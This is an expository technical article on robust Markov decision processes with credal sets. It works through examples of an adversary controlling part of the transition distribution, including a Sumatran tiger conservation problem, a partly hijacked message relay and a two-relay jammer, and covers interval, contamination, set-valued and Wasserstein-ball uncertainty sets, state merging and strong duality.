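# Robust Markov decision processes with credal sets, when an attacker controls part of the transition distribution

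## Markov decision processes, credal sets and attackers with partial control

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that responds partly at random. In the standard version, the agent knows the probability of every response. In a robust MDP, each combination of situation and action instead has a set of possible probability distributions, and the agent looks for a way of acting that works well even under the worst of them. Such sets arise when part of the world behaves stably while another part is unknown or controlled by an opponent. For example, someone who sends a message through a relay may have good data on how often uncompromised machines drop a packet, but none on what a hijacked machine will do.

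### The decision process

An MDP has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent observes the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from a distribution $P(s,a)$. The transition kernel $P$ is the table of these distributions, one for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

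A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may use the entire history so far, and it may randomise; a stationary policy uses only the current state. Later rewards count for less: the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$ is the expected total,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

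and the value of a state is the discounted return of an agent that starts there. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at every step, that the process stops and pays nothing more. According to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, that was the original model in the 1950s.

In a simple example with two states, a local population of Sumatran tigers is either extant or extinct, and extinction is permanent. Each year a conservation group either manages the population with anti-poaching measures or does nothing and spends the money elsewhere. The probability that the tigers die out within the year is 0.06 with management. Suppose for now that it is 0.08 without management. Suppose too that a year with tigers is worth 1, management costs 0.2 per year, the reward after extinction is always 0, and $\gamma=0.9$.

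If the group never manages, the value $v$ of the extant state is one year's reward plus the discounted value of still having tigers next year, so $v = 1 + 0.9\cdot 0.92\,v$, which gives $v = 1/0.172 \approx 5.81$. If it always manages, $v = 0.8 + 0.9\cdot 0.94\,v$, which gives $v = 0.8/0.154 \approx 5.19$. Never managing is therefore optimal. Policies that alternate or randomise can't do better, because an MDP with a known kernel always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

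The 0.08 probability of extinction without management is uncertain because it depends on how well the core subpopulations connect with one another, which is hard to measure. The conservationists' best estimate is 0.08 if connectivity is 50% and 0.2 if it is 25%. At 0.2, the value of doing nothing drops to $1/0.28\approx 3.57$ and management is clearly better. Management becomes the better choice above about 0.103, so an error of a few hundredths in one entry of the kernel can reverse the decision. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui start from the same problem in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (2005): optimal solutions can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, and estimates of those probabilities are often poor in practice.

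### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. This is a natural assumption for an opponent, since anyone who can pick either of two distributions can also choose between them at random. In the tiger example, the credal set for "do nothing" contains all distributions with an extinction probability between 0.08 and 0.2. The set for "manage" has a single member, so it is equivalent to an ordinary distribution.

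The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ over a credal set $K$ is the smallest expected value that any member gives it:

$$\underline{E}_K[f]=\min_{p\in K}\sum_x p(x)f(x).$$

A ticket that pays 10 if the unmanaged tigers survive the year has an expected payout between 8 and 9.2, so its lower expectation is 8. The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the highest price at which a cautious buyer would definitely take the ticket.

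Lower expectations do not add up the way ordinary ones do. A second ticket, paying 10 if the tigers die out, has a lower expectation of 0.8. Someone who holds both tickets gets 10 for certain, yet the two lower expectations sum to only 8.8, because the worst distribution for the first ticket (extinction at 0.2) is the best one for the second, and only one distribution can hold at a time. Adding up separate worst cases therefore gives a figure that is safe but may be too pessimistic.

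Both adjectives in the definition matter. Distributions over finitely many outcomes form a bounded region, so a closed set of them is compact, and a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its minimum. Without closedness, a minimum may not exist. For example, if the extinction probability had to stay strictly below 0.2, the ticket's expected payout could get arbitrarily close to 8 without reaching it, so there would be no worst distribution.

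An extreme point of a convex credal set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. In the tiger example, the extreme points are the two ends of the interval, 0.08 and 0.2. Expected value is linear in the distribution, so if $p$ is a mixture of $q$ and $q'$, its expected value is the same mixture of theirs, and at least one of $q$ and $q'$ has an expected value no higher than that of $p$. Some extreme point therefore always attains the minimum, and a search for the worst case only needs to check the extreme points. How much work this saves depends on the shape of the set. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval and has at most two extreme points. With three, it is a convex region inside a triangle, which may have a few corners, many corners, or a round edge on which every point is extreme.

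### The guaranteed value

Now let the kernel vary. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every kernel that is possible, across all states and actions together. It helps to imagine a second player, here the attacker, who picks from $\mathcal{P}$ in order to hurt the agent. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey for readers from AI and formal verification, call this player nature; other writers say adversary, or Murphy. The robust MDP problem is

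$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P),$$

and the resulting number is the guaranteed value, the most that the agent can secure against every choice open to the attacker. The agent commits to a policy first and the attacker answers it. Writing "max" and "min" presumes that somebody can reach both, and Grand-Clément proves this under mild conditions. If $\mathcal{P}$ is compact, every policy has a worst kernel. An optimal policy exists for any nonempty $\mathcal{P}$ at all, although it may have to remember the past, which an agent with a known kernel never needs to do.

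The highest value the group can guarantee for the tigers is 5.19. Permanent management earns this value whatever the unmanaged extinction probability is. To see that no policy can guarantee more, suppose the attacker fixes that probability at 0.2. Skipping management for one year and then resuming it yields $1+0.9\cdot0.8\cdot5.19\approx4.74$, which is worse than managing throughout. Since one-year deviations do not improve on permanent management, neither do longer ones. No policy therefore beats 5.19 against this kernel, so none can guarantee more than 5.19 against all of them. If the true probability turns out to be 0.08, the group will have given up about 0.62 in value in exchange for the guarantee.

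Checking only the extreme points is enough for one step, where the expectation is linear, but it can fail over many steps, where the expected return involves products of probabilities. Suppose that two successive moves each go left with the same probability $p$, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent loses everything only if the first move goes left and the second goes right. The loss then has probability $p(1-p)$, which the attacker maximizes by choosing $p=1/2$, the midpoint of the set. If the attacker may instead choose separately for each state and action, a condition known as rectangularity, the problem splits into single steps and the extreme points are enough again.

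### Ignorance and an opponent's freedom

The maximin formula does not distinguish between two quite different reasons for using a set, although they call for different behaviour once observations arrive.

The tiger interval expresses ignorance about a true connectivity that a survey could find. Grand-Clément describes the usual way to build such a set from data, which is to include every kernel whose entries lie within some $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies, with a smaller $\epsilon$ for transitions that the data cover well. The agent's guarantee then holds with at least the probability that the true kernel lies in the set. The set can shrink with more data, and in the limit the model becomes an ordinary MDP.

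Suppose instead that the interval comes from a poaching ring that can push the yearly extinction probability anywhere from 0.08 to 0.2. A record of twenty quiet years at 0.08 does not limit what the ring can do in the next one, and the ring may have kept quiet on purpose. More years of counting will not narrow this interval, but a fence or an arrest might, because these change what the ring is able to do.

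Confusing the two cases can lead to bad decisions either way. If a group narrows the ring's interval to fit the quiet years, it will stop managing because it expects 5.81, when it could get only 3.57. A group that treats its own ignorance as a permanent attacker may keep paying for patrols when one survey would have shown that it could stop.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much an agent can gain by learning. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which is which. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and from either state the agent returns to choose again. If the arrangement is permanent, the agent can choose at random once, observe the result, and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, this policy guarantees an expected discounted reward of about 4.29. If an opponent may secretly swap the two actions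 before every choice, the observation is useless, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time, which yields about 2.37.

The set of possible kernels in this example has only two members, so it is not convex. A credal set must be convex, so it also has to include their mixtures, and under one of these mixtures each action leads to the good state half the time. If that kernel holds throughout, the agent has nothing to learn, and the guarantee falls back to 2.37 even though no one switches kernels. Adding the mixtures does not lower the guaranteed value of a single step, but it can lower the long-run guarantee by almost half when the agent knows only that one of two kernels is correct.

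Both reasons apply when an attacker has partial control. Observations can narrow the agent's estimate of the fixed part of the transition distribution, but the attacker's range of choices stays the same however long the agent observes.

### Origins and competing names

Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs back to Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They treated the unknown kernel both as a game and in a Bayesian way. For the game, they gave variants of policy iteration, a standard method that improves a policy in rounds. They covered both the max-min case and the optimistic max-max case, in which the unknown probabilities turn out in the agent's favour. Silver (1963) had already studied the question at MIT in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*.

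Sets of distributions have a separate history in philosophy and statistics. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) is a standard reference for credal sets as a representation of belief, and Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the wider field its name and much of its theory. Research on Markov decision processes came close to this work in *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities* (1994), which uses finitely many linear inequalities to describe the possible distributions for each state and action. These inequalities define a credal set with finitely many corners. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) treats the simpler case of an upper and a lower bound on each probability and reward. Most of the later literature builds on two works from 2005, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming*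 and the paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Some of these models have more than one name in the literature. An interval MDP, or bounded-parameter MDP, puts bounds on individual transition probabilities. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), the journal version of the report by Givan and his colleagues, presents it as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters. An MDP with imprecise probabilities replaces the single transition distributions of an ordinary MDP with what *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) calls "transition credal sets". The more recent term "supra-MDP" also refers to a model with one credal set for each state and action, from which an attacker may choose again at every step. An imprecise Markov chain, the subject of *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021), is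 the same kind of model without actions.

"Robust MDP" is the broadest of these terms, since its uncertainty set may be any set of kernels, including one in which the probabilities in different states depend on each other. A theorem about all robust MDPs therefore covers interval MDPs, but an algorithm for interval MDPs may fail on a general robust MDP. In the general case, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

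## Writing down what the attacker controls as a set of distributions

Before computing a policy, the modeller has to turn what they know about the system into a credal set for each state and action. If a set leaves out something the attacker can do, the computed value is no longer a guarantee, whereas including something the attacker can't do keeps the guarantee valid but makes it lower than it needs to be.

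For each state and action, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every state that could come next.
2. Mark the probability mass that the attacker cannot touch, and the successors it goes to.
3. Say which successors the remaining mass may go to.
4. Add caps where something limits how much mass the attacker can put on a successor.
5. Check that at least one distribution meets all of these conditions.

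### The relay example

A sender in a start state can send a message directly or through a relay. In both cases the outcome is delivered, retry or lost. A delivered message is worth 1 and a lost one 0. After a retry, the sender returns to the start state and chooses again, with a discount factor of 0.9. Direct sending involves no attacker, and its credal set has the single member $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, which lists the probabilities of delivered, retry and lost in that order.

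The relay consists of ten machines, and each message goes to one of them at random. An attacker has hijacked three. The seven honest machines handle 0.7 of all messages, and this is the fixed mass, with 0.6 on delivery and 0.1 on retry. The attacker decides what happens to the other 0.3. One of the hijacked machines keeps backup copies that the attacker cannot delete, so a message that lands there may be late but cannot be lost. The attacker can therefore put at most 0.2 on lost.

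Let $r$ and $\ell$ be the amounts that the attacker puts on retry and lost. The rest of its 0.3 goes to delivered, which gives the credal set

$$K_{\text{relay}}=\{(0.9-r-\ell,\;0.1+r,\;\ell)\;:\;r\ge 0,\;\;0\le \ell\le 0.2,\;\;r+\ell\le 0.3\}.$$

The set is not empty, since $r=\ell=0$ meets every condition. To find its extreme points, draw the allowed pairs $(r,\ell)$ in a plane. Four lines bound the region: $r=0$, $\ell=0$, $\ell=0.2$ and $r+\ell=0.3$. Each corner is a point where two of the lines meet, and there are six pairs of lines to try. The lines $\ell=0$ and $\ell=0.2$ are parallel. The lines $r=0$ and $r+\ell=0.3$ meet at $\ell=0.3$, which breaks the cap. The other four pairs give the extreme points:

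| Lines that meet | $(r,\ell)$ | Delivered, retry, lost | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0$, $\ell=0$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ | delivers everything |
| $r+\ell=0.3$, $\ell=0$ | $(0.3,0)$ | $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ | delays everything |
| $r=0$, $\ell=0.2$ | $(0,0.2)$ | $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ | loses what it can, delivers the rest |
| $r+\ell=0.3$, $\ell=0.2$ | $(0.1,0.2)$ | $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ | loses what it can, delays the rest |

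Each step of the procedure can go wrong. A successor missing from the list gets probability zero in every distribution, so an accidental omission introduces a strong assumption. If a hijacked machine could forge a receipt, for example, "lost, but the sender believes it arrived" would have to be a fourth outcome. Probability mass can be treated as fixed only if the attacker cannot change it, and a steady past frequency does not establish that. A cap has to apply to a single step, so a limit on how many messages the attacker can lose in a day does not fit here, because it links choices in different states.

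The last step detects descriptions that contradict themselves. Suppose hijacked machines can only lose messages, but the cap stays at 0.2. The attacker must then assign probability 0.3 to message loss when the cap allows at most 0.2, so no distribution satisfies the description.

### Fixed mass, a free remainder and contamination

In general, let $b(s')$ be the fixed mass on successor $s'$, and let $\epsilon=1-\sum_{s'}b(s')$ be what is left. Without caps, the credal set is

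$$K=\Big\{b+q\;:\;q(s')\ge 0,\;\sum_{s'}q(s')=\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Each extreme point of this set puts all of $\epsilon$ on one successor, so there is one extreme point per successor. The lower expectation of $f$ is $\sum_{s'} b(s')f(s') + \epsilon \min_{s'} f(s')$, where the first term comes from the fixed mass and the second from the attacker. This form fits an attacker that fully controls some of the routes, machines or people through which a transition can pass and has no influence on the others.

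Contamination is the same set in a different notation, which Peter Huber made standard in robust statistics:

$$K=\{(1-\epsilon)\,p+\epsilon\, q\;:\;q\text{ any distribution}\}.$$

In a contamination model, the transition follows a known distribution $p$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, and with probability $\epsilon$ the attacker chooses the next state's distribution freely. Without its cap, the relay would be a contamination model with $\epsilon=0.3$ and $p=(6/7,\,1/7,\,0)$, the record of the honest machines alone. The attacker could then also choose $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$. The cap removes this corner of the set and creates two others, $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$.

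The distribution $p$ must describe the transitions that the attacker does not take over, which is easy to get wrong when the data come from before the attack. Suppose that the relay used to deliver 0.9 of all messages and return 0.1, and that all the returns came from the seven machines that are still honest. Contaminating the old record $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ with $\epsilon=0.3$ gives a fixed mass of 0.63 on delivered. The true figure is 0.6, because the machines the attacker seized had delivered every message they handled. An attacker that can choose its targets will often seize the most reliable machines.

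### Probability intervals

In an interval MDP with lower bounds $l(s')$ and upper bounds $u(s')$, the credal set is

$$K=\Big\{p\;:\;l(s')\le p(s')\le u(s')\text{ for every }s',\;\sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Big\}.$$

Interval bounds are equivalent to fixed mass with a cap on each successor. The lower bounds are the fixed mass, and the gap $u(s')-l(s')$ is the most the attacker can add to $s'$. For the relay, the intervals $[0.6, 0.9]$ for delivered, $[0.1, 0.4]$ for retry and $[0, 0.2]$ for lost describe exactly the set with the four corners above. An interval set is nonempty if every lower bound is at most its upper bound, the lower bounds sum to at most 1, and the upper bounds sum to at least 1.

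Some of the bounds that people write down are out of reach, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. The lecture slides of PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic systems, give the example of two successors with intervals $[0.1, 0.4]$ and $[0.5, 0.8]$. The first probability can never be 0.1, since the second would have to be 0.9. The tightened intervals are $[0.2, 0.4]$ and $[0.6, 0.8]$. In general, the reachable bounds are

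$$l'(s')=\max\Big[l(s'),\,1-\sum_{t\ne s'}u(t)\Big],\qquad u'(s')=\min\Big[u(s'),\,1-\sum_{t\ne s'}l(t)\Big].$$

The total probability of the other successors can be anything between the sum of their lower bounds and the sum of their upper bounds, and $s'$ must get the remainder. If the set is nonempty, one tightening pass with the original bounds is therefore enough. In the relay example, someone might leave the upper bounds for delivered and retry at 1, since no cap applies to them. Tightening lowers these to $1-0.1-0=0.9$ and $1-0.6-0=0.4$.

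Tightening the bounds does not change the set. It makes each bound attainable on its own, so that nobody plans for a retry probability of 1 that cannot occur. Even when the bounds are tight, no single distribution reaches all of them. For example, the relay's upper bounds sum to 1.5.

A lower bound of zero can give a very different result from a small positive one. The PRISM slides describe an action that leads to a goal with a probability between $\epsilon$ and 0.1, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If $\epsilon$ is positive, however small, an agent that keeps trying eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but if $\epsilon$ is zero, the attacker can block it forever. Suilen and colleagues therefore define interval MDPs so that each transition is either absent or has a positive lower bound, which keeps the standard algorithms for undiscounted objectives tractable.

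If the attacker can close a route, the correct lower bound is zero, and raising it slightly for convenience excludes that attack from the model. Discounting makes the problem much milder. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case value at $\epsilon=0.001$ is about 0.01, and it falls smoothly to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

### General linear constraints

Intervals limit one successor at a time. Sometimes the attacker's limits concern several outcomes together. For example, "lost" might be split into "dropped" and "corrupted", with a cap of 0.2 on the two combined. Intervals of $[0, 0.2]$ for each would let the attacker drop 0.2 and corrupt another 0.1. The remedy is to write the combined cap as an inequality of its own. The general form is

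$$K=\{p\;:\;Ap\le d,\;\;p(s')\ge 0,\;\;\sum_{s'}p(s')=1\},$$

where each row of the matrix $A$, with its entry in the vector $d$, states one limit. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the term "polytopic" for sets of this kind.

Linear constraints can also express trade-offs. Suppose that, instead of obeying the cap, the relay's attacker must avoid detection by delaying at least two messages for each one it loses. Then $r\ge 2\ell$, and it can lose at most 0.1, which requires it to delay the other 0.2. Intervals would have to allow any loss between 0 and 0.1 and any delay between 0 and 0.3, so they would include an attacker that loses 0.1 and delays nothing.

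This freedom requires more computation. Checking that the set is nonempty takes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints, and so does each search for the worst distribution. *Factored Markov Decision Process with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (Delgado, de Barros and colleagues) identifies repeatedly solving an optimisation problem as the main bottleneck for MDPs with such credal sets. Listing the set's corners in advance is not always practical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of successors.

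### Mass on sets of successors

Another way to describe partial control is to give known probabilities to sets of successors and let the attacker choose within each set. Let $m(\Theta)$ be the probability of the set $\Theta$, with all these masses summing to 1. A distribution $p$ belongs to the credal set if

$$p(s')=\sum_{\Theta}m(\Theta)\,\alpha_\Theta(s'),$$

where $\alpha_\Theta$ is any distribution on the members of $\Theta$. Mass on a single successor is fixed. Mass on the set of all successors is completely free, so contamination is the case in which $1-\epsilon$ lies on single successors and $\epsilon$ on the whole set.

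The relay fits this form exactly. The honest machines put 0.6 on {delivered} and 0.1 on {retry}. The machine with the backup puts 0.1 on {delivered, retry}, and the other two hijacked machines together put 0.2 on {delivered, retry, lost}. The machine that causes the cap has its own entry, so the cap is no longer a separate condition.

MDPs built this way have the name "MDPs with set-valued transitions". Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros (2007), in *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty*, proposed them to unite two kinds of planning. Probabilistic planning assumes that every outcome has a known probability, whereas nondeterministic planning assumes only a list of possible outcomes. They treated these as the two ends of a continuum, and derived a simplified version of the equation that optimal values satisfy. The simplification comes from the lower expectation,

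$$\underline{E}_K[f]=\sum_\Theta m(\Theta)\min_{s'\in\Theta}f(s'),$$

which needs no linear program. The attacker looks at each set separately and picks its worst member.

*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to a vehicle that moves goods between warehouses. When the vehicle tries to go from warehouse 2 to warehouse 7, it moves correctly with probability 0.8 and goes to warehouse 6 instead with probability 0.2. In either case, a human operator may send it to warehouse 5. The model therefore assigns mass 0.8 to the set {7, 5} and 0.2 to {6, 5}. The probability of reaching warehouse 7 can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and the probability of reaching warehouse 5 is 1 if the operator always intervenes. The known motor noise does not protect the vehicle here, because the operator acts after the noise.

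The same structure appears when the agent itself makes errors. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) models an agent that sometimes executes an action other than the one it intended, in an environment whose responses have no known probabilities. Each action leads to a set of possible successors, and the probability of executing that action is the mass assigned to the set as a whole.

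The set can represent missing information instead of an opponent. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) describes a robot that moves on a map of hexagonal regions and knows which region it is in, but not where in that region. It moves forward correctly with probability 0.8, but because its exact position is unknown, that move may end in either of two neighbouring regions.

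Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the underlying theory, in which the lower probability of an event is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside it. Shafer called this lower probability a belief function. Not every credal set comes from a belief function. Suppose an attacker controls the whole distribution over three outcomes but can give each a probability of at most 0.5. Each single outcome has a lower probability of 0, and each pair has a lower probability of 0.5. To reproduce this, each of the three pairs would need a mass of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but the masses must add up to 1.

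Intervals also cannot express some constraints. With mass 0.5 on $\{w,x\}$ and 0.5 on $\{y,z\}$, each outcome has a probability between 0 and 0.5, but intervals with these bounds would also allow $w$ and $x$ to have a total probability of 1. The choice between the two forms should therefore depend on the attacker's actual limits. Intervals suit caps on the probabilities of individual outcomes, while mass on sets suits cases where the probability that the attacker chooses the outcome is known. General linear constraints can express both.

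### Balls around a nominal distribution

Much of the literature starts from a nominal distribution $\hat p$ and includes everything within some distance of it. With the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities, the set is

$$K=\Big\{p\;:\;\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le \delta\Big\}.$$

Suilen and colleagues explain how to find the worst member. The attacker adds $\delta/2$ to the probability of the successor with the lowest value, as long as that probability stays below 1, and takes the same amount away from the others, starting with the most valuable. Any successor can receive the added mass if it has the lowest value. This makes sense for estimation error, since a finite sample can be wrong in any direction, but it is a poor model of an attacker who controls one particular part of the system.

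If the nominal distribution is the relay's record from before the hijack, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, a ball around it needs a radius of at least 0.6 to include $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, which results when the attacker delays everything it handles. That ball also contains $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$, where the probability of loss is 0.3 although the attacker can raise it to at most 0.2, and $(0.7, 0, 0.3)$, where the honest machines' retries have also disappeared. Shrinking the radius to 0.4 lowers the maximum probability of loss to 0.2, but leaves out both $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. Any ball around this centre therefore either leaves out a possible attack or includes distributions the attacker can't produce.

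A ball of radius 0.35 around a better centre, $(0.75, 0.225, 0.025)$, contains all four corners of the relay set and limits the loss to 0.2. But it still allows delivery to fall to 0.575, below the 0.6 that the honest machines ensure. Finding such a centre also requires knowing the true set, and once the set is known there is little reason to replace it with a ball.

The $L_1$ distance treats all successors as equally far apart, whereas the Wasserstein distance accounts for how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance for noise that pushes a physical system away from its intended position.

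A Wasserstein ball is more natural for an attacker that makes small changes, such as slightly altering a position signal. But in its simplest version, moving 1% of the probability by 100 metres counts the same as moving all of it by one metre, so the ball includes rare but enormous jumps. If the attacker cannot cause such jumps, the set needs an additional limit on how far any probability mass can move.

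### Credal sets from merging states

Credal sets also arise when no one is attacking and every probability is known, because people often shrink a large model by merging similar states. Suppose an honest relay returns a message with probability 0.1 when it is idle and 0.4 when it is busy, and delivers it otherwise. If a smaller model merges "start, relay idle" and "start, relay busy" into one start state, the probability of a retry from that state is no longer a single number but can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4.

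In general, let $\phi$ map each original state to its merged state. For an original state $s$ and action $a$, add up the probabilities of all successors that end up in the same merged state, and call the resulting distribution $\phi_*P(s,a)$. The credal set of a merged state $x$ contains all of these distributions and their mixtures:

$$\tilde K(x,a)=\mathrm{conv}\{\phi_*P(s,a)\;:\;\phi(s)=x\}.$$

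If there are finitely many original states, this set has finitely many corners. If an attacker already controls part of the original model, each original state contributes a set of distributions instead of a single distribution, and the merged set is the closed convex hull of the union of these sets.

The main benefit is that a bound on the loss in the merged model also holds in the original one. Suppose a policy uses only merged states and past actions, and its expected loss in the merged model is at most $B$ whatever the attacker does. Now run the same policy in the original MDP. At some step the agent is in merged state $x$ with history $h$ and takes action $a$. The true state $s$ is hidden from it, but $s$ has some probability $w(s\mid h)$ given that history. The next merged state then has the distribution

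$$\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=x}w(s\mid h)\,\phi_*P(s,a),$$

which is a mixture of members of $\tilde K(x,a)$ and therefore a member itself. The same holds at every step. The original MDP thus behaves like one particular attacker in the merged model, and $B$ already covers every attacker.

The argument requires the loss to depend only on the merged state and the action. If the loss differs between the original states, the merged model must use the highest one. The bound must also hold against an attacker whose choices depend on the history, because the weights $w(s\mid h)$ can change from step to step even though the original kernel is fixed.

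The bound may be loose. In the merged relay model, two attempts in a row can both end in a retry with probability $0.4\cdot 0.4=0.16$. If the real relay is never busy twice in a row, the true probability is at most $0.4\cdot0.1=0.04$. The best policy for the merged model may also be far from optimal in the original, since it cannot react to a busy relay and guards against sequences that never occur.

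Suilen and colleagues report that early work on bounded-parameter MDPs had already identified merging states as an application, and that control theorists now use it to reduce continuous systems to finite ones. Gracia and colleagues do this for noisy systems in which a controller switches between a fixed number of modes. They divide the continuous space into regions and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving between regions under the nominal noise. These intervals account only for the unknown position inside a region. They then enlarge the resulting sets of distributions to cover every noise distribution in the Wasserstein ball, so that one robust MDP includes both the error from merging and the uncertainty about the noise. A strategy computed on this model can be translated into one for the original system, with lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system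 reaches its target safely.

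## Settling what the attacker sees and when it must commit

The credal sets limit what the attacker can do in one step, but they do not specify what it knows when it acts or whether it can change its choice later. The guaranteed value can depend heavily on both. A committed attacker picks one transition kernel at the start and keeps it, whereas an adaptive attacker can choose again at every step, using the history so far.

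Either kind of attacker knows the agent's policy, because in the maximin formula the attacker chooses its response after the policy is fixed. If the policy picks actions at random, for example by tossing a coin, knowing it gives the attacker the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take.

### Three moments at which an adaptive attacker can act

Grand-Clément distinguishes three information models, according to when the attacker has to fix the distribution of the next state:

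- **After the state and the action.** The attacker picks one distribution, for the action the agent has just taken. A hijacked machine that is holding a message is in this position, since it already knows that the sender chose the relay.
- **After the state but before the action.** The attacker has to pick a distribution for every action the agent might take. This describes a saboteur who knows the situation but must be in place before the sender chooses a route.
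- **Before the state.** The attacker has to pick a whole kernel for the coming step, without knowing which state the agent will be in.

An attacker that acts later knows more and can do at least as much damage.

These moments correspond to conditions on the uncertainty set. A set $\mathcal P$ is state-action rectangular if the attacker can choose separately for each state and action, so that

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a},$$

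where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is a set of distributions over next states. It is state rectangular if the attacker can choose separately for each state, so that

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s}.$$

Here a member of $\mathcal P_s$ is a list with one distribution for each action, and its entries may depend on one another. The set $\mathcal P$ is state rectangular if, for any two kernels in $\mathcal P$, every kernel that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest also belongs to $\mathcal P$. The condition for state-action rectangularity is the same, except that the choice of which kernel to copy is made separately for each state-action pair.

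An attacker that moves after the action is chosen picks only one distribution at a time, so constraints linking its choices for different actions do not restrict it. Grand-Clément shows that replacing $\mathcal P$ with the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains it gives such an attacker no extra power. For an attacker that moves after the state is known but before the action is chosen, the same holds with the smallest state rectangular set that contains $\mathcal P$.

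Writing a separate credal set for each state and action therefore gives the attacker as much power as if it could see the action. This makes no difference in the relay example, because the attacker has no choice to make under direct sending that could be linked to its choice for the relay.

An attacker that must commit before seeing the state loses nothing if the credal set is state-rectangular, because it can prepare its preferred response for every state in advance. Committing early hurts it only when its choice in one state limits its choices in others.

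### Two relays and one jammer

Suppose the sender can now choose between two relays, and the attacker has one jammer. The attacker sets a number $p$ between 0 and 1 by positioning the jammer. Relay 1 then delivers with probability $p$ and relay 2 with probability $1-p$. The resulting credal set is state rectangular but not state-action rectangular, because one number fixes both distributions.

If the sender uses relay 1 with probability $x$, the message arrives with probability

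$$xp+(1-x)(1-p).$$

If the attacker sees which relay the sender has chosen and can still move the jammer, it sets $p=0$ against relay 1 and $p=1$ against relay 2. No message arrives, so the guaranteed value is 0 for every policy.

If the attacker has to position the jammer first, the sender can toss a coin to choose a relay. With $x=1/2$, the message arrives with probability 1/2 for every $p$. The sender can't guarantee more than that, because at $p=1/2$ both relays deliver half the time. A sender that does not randomise still gets 0, since the attacker knows the policy and so knows which relay to jam.

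A modeller who gave each relay its own credal set, with a delivery probability anywhere from 0 to 1, would compute a guaranteed value of 0 here. Together, those sets allow a kernel in which both relays fail, which would require a second jammer. The result is still a valid guarantee, but it leaves out everything the sender gains because the attacker has only one jammer.

### Strong duality and stationary policies

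The main theorem about state rectangular sets also requires them to be compact and convex. For such a set,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over stationary policies. No policy that uses the history can guarantee more, and one stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. On the left, the agent commits to a policy and the attacker answers. On the right, the attacker commits to a kernel and the agent answers. Answering second is never a disadvantage, so the right side is always at least as large as the left. Strong duality means that the two are equal, so neither player loses anything by revealing its plan first.

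Strong duality holds exactly when some policy and kernel are best responses to each other. For one message in the jammer example, these are $x=1/2$ and $p=1/2$. A kernel that is worst for the optimal policy can still be a poor one for the attacker to commit to. Against the coin toss $x=1/2$, $p=0$ is as bad for the sender as any other choice, but if the attacker committed to $p=0$ in advance, the sender could switch to relay 2 and deliver everything.

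The theorem guarantees a stationary optimal policy, but that policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément shows that the agent needs to mix at most $\dim(\mathcal P_s) + 1$ actions in state $s$. If the attacker can only choose among kernels on a line, as with the jammer, the agent never needs to mix more than two actions in a state, however many are available.

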